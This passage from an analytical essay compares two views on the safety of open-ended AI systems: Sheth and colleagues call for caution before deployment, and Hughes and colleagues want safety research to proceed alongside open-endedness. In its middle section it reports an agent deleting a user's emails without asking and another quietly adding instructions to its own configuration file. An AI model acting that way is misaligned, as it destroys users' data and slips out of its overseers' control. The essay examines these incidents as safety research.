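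The argument about unanticipated tasks therefore doesn't rule out purposes, since a user can state a purpose later or make it broad enough to cover tasks nobody has listed. But the robot must still be able to sense what the user cares about, such as whether a jar is airtight.

### Systems built to surprise

In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026, first released in 2025), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that the property that makes these systems open-ended also makes them hard to predict. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to keep producing novelty, so inspectors who approve a system today can't assume it will keep doing the kinds of things they have seen.

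To describe the danger, they define the risk of an artifact A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm it does and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is at most some threshold ε. One artifact can pass this test while a later one from the same system fails it.

This is a strong argument against approving a system once and for all, but it doesn't show that harm will follow. A robot that played new tunes on the pans forever could meet the novelty condition without hurting anyone. The novelty condition also concerns an observer who has stopped learning, whereas under the learnability condition an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend continuous monitoring, and accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment.

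They also argue that open-ended systems are hard to control. Such a system may have no fixed objective for designers to adjust, and rules that suited it early on may stop working as it changes. Two of their examples come from OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. One agent began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. It was pursuing an ordinary task, so the incident illustrates the risks of unreliable memory more than those of open-endedness. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This example is closer to their concern, because the agent was changing the rules meant to guide it.

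Their boldest claim is that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. As evidence, they report that OpenClaw's registry grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that security fell behind, but it doesn't show that this was unavoidable. A better monitor might catch more dangerous skills without slowing the system or making it less inventive.

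Sheth and colleagues' remedies include limits on how far exploration may stray from behaviour known to be safe, and on how much each new artifact may differ from the last. A kitchen robot could practise on plastic cups before it touched porcelain, but if the limits were too tight, it might never try lifting the wire clasp on a jar. Sheth and colleagues accept looser limits for games and art than for robotics, where mistakes can be irreversible.

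### Guidance that people can follow

Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful about guiding open-ended systems, although they also take the dangers seriously. They want such systems to seek knowledge that people can understand and benefit from. Language models could help because they have learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting. The definition of open-endedness is also linked to safety, because a system stops being open-ended for people if its creations become too complex for them to learn from. Designers who want it to remain open-ended therefore have a reason to make it explain itself or teach its users.

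That link does more to ensure that people can understand a system's discoveries than that they benefit from them. A system that kept inventing new poisons would meet both conditions, and people could learn a great deal from it. Hughes and colleagues recognise the danger of discoveries with harmful uses, and say that nobody yet knows how to direct a system towards an objective effectively while keeping it open-ended. They add that a good solution would also have to bring unexpected and possibly important results to people's attention, since users can't ask about things they haven't imagined.

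The two groups differ mainly over timing. Sheth and colleagues want the risks examined before large-scale deployment. Hughes and colleagues want research on safety and open-endedness to proceed together, because they expect the solutions to depend on how the systems are designed. These positions are compatible if researchers develop both safety and open-endedness in places where mistakes do little harm. In a small example of such work, giving the simulated arm a purpose made it better with the cube its user had mentioned and worse with the other one. A household that described its purposes too narrowly would therefore have a robot less prepared for anything else the household later wanted.
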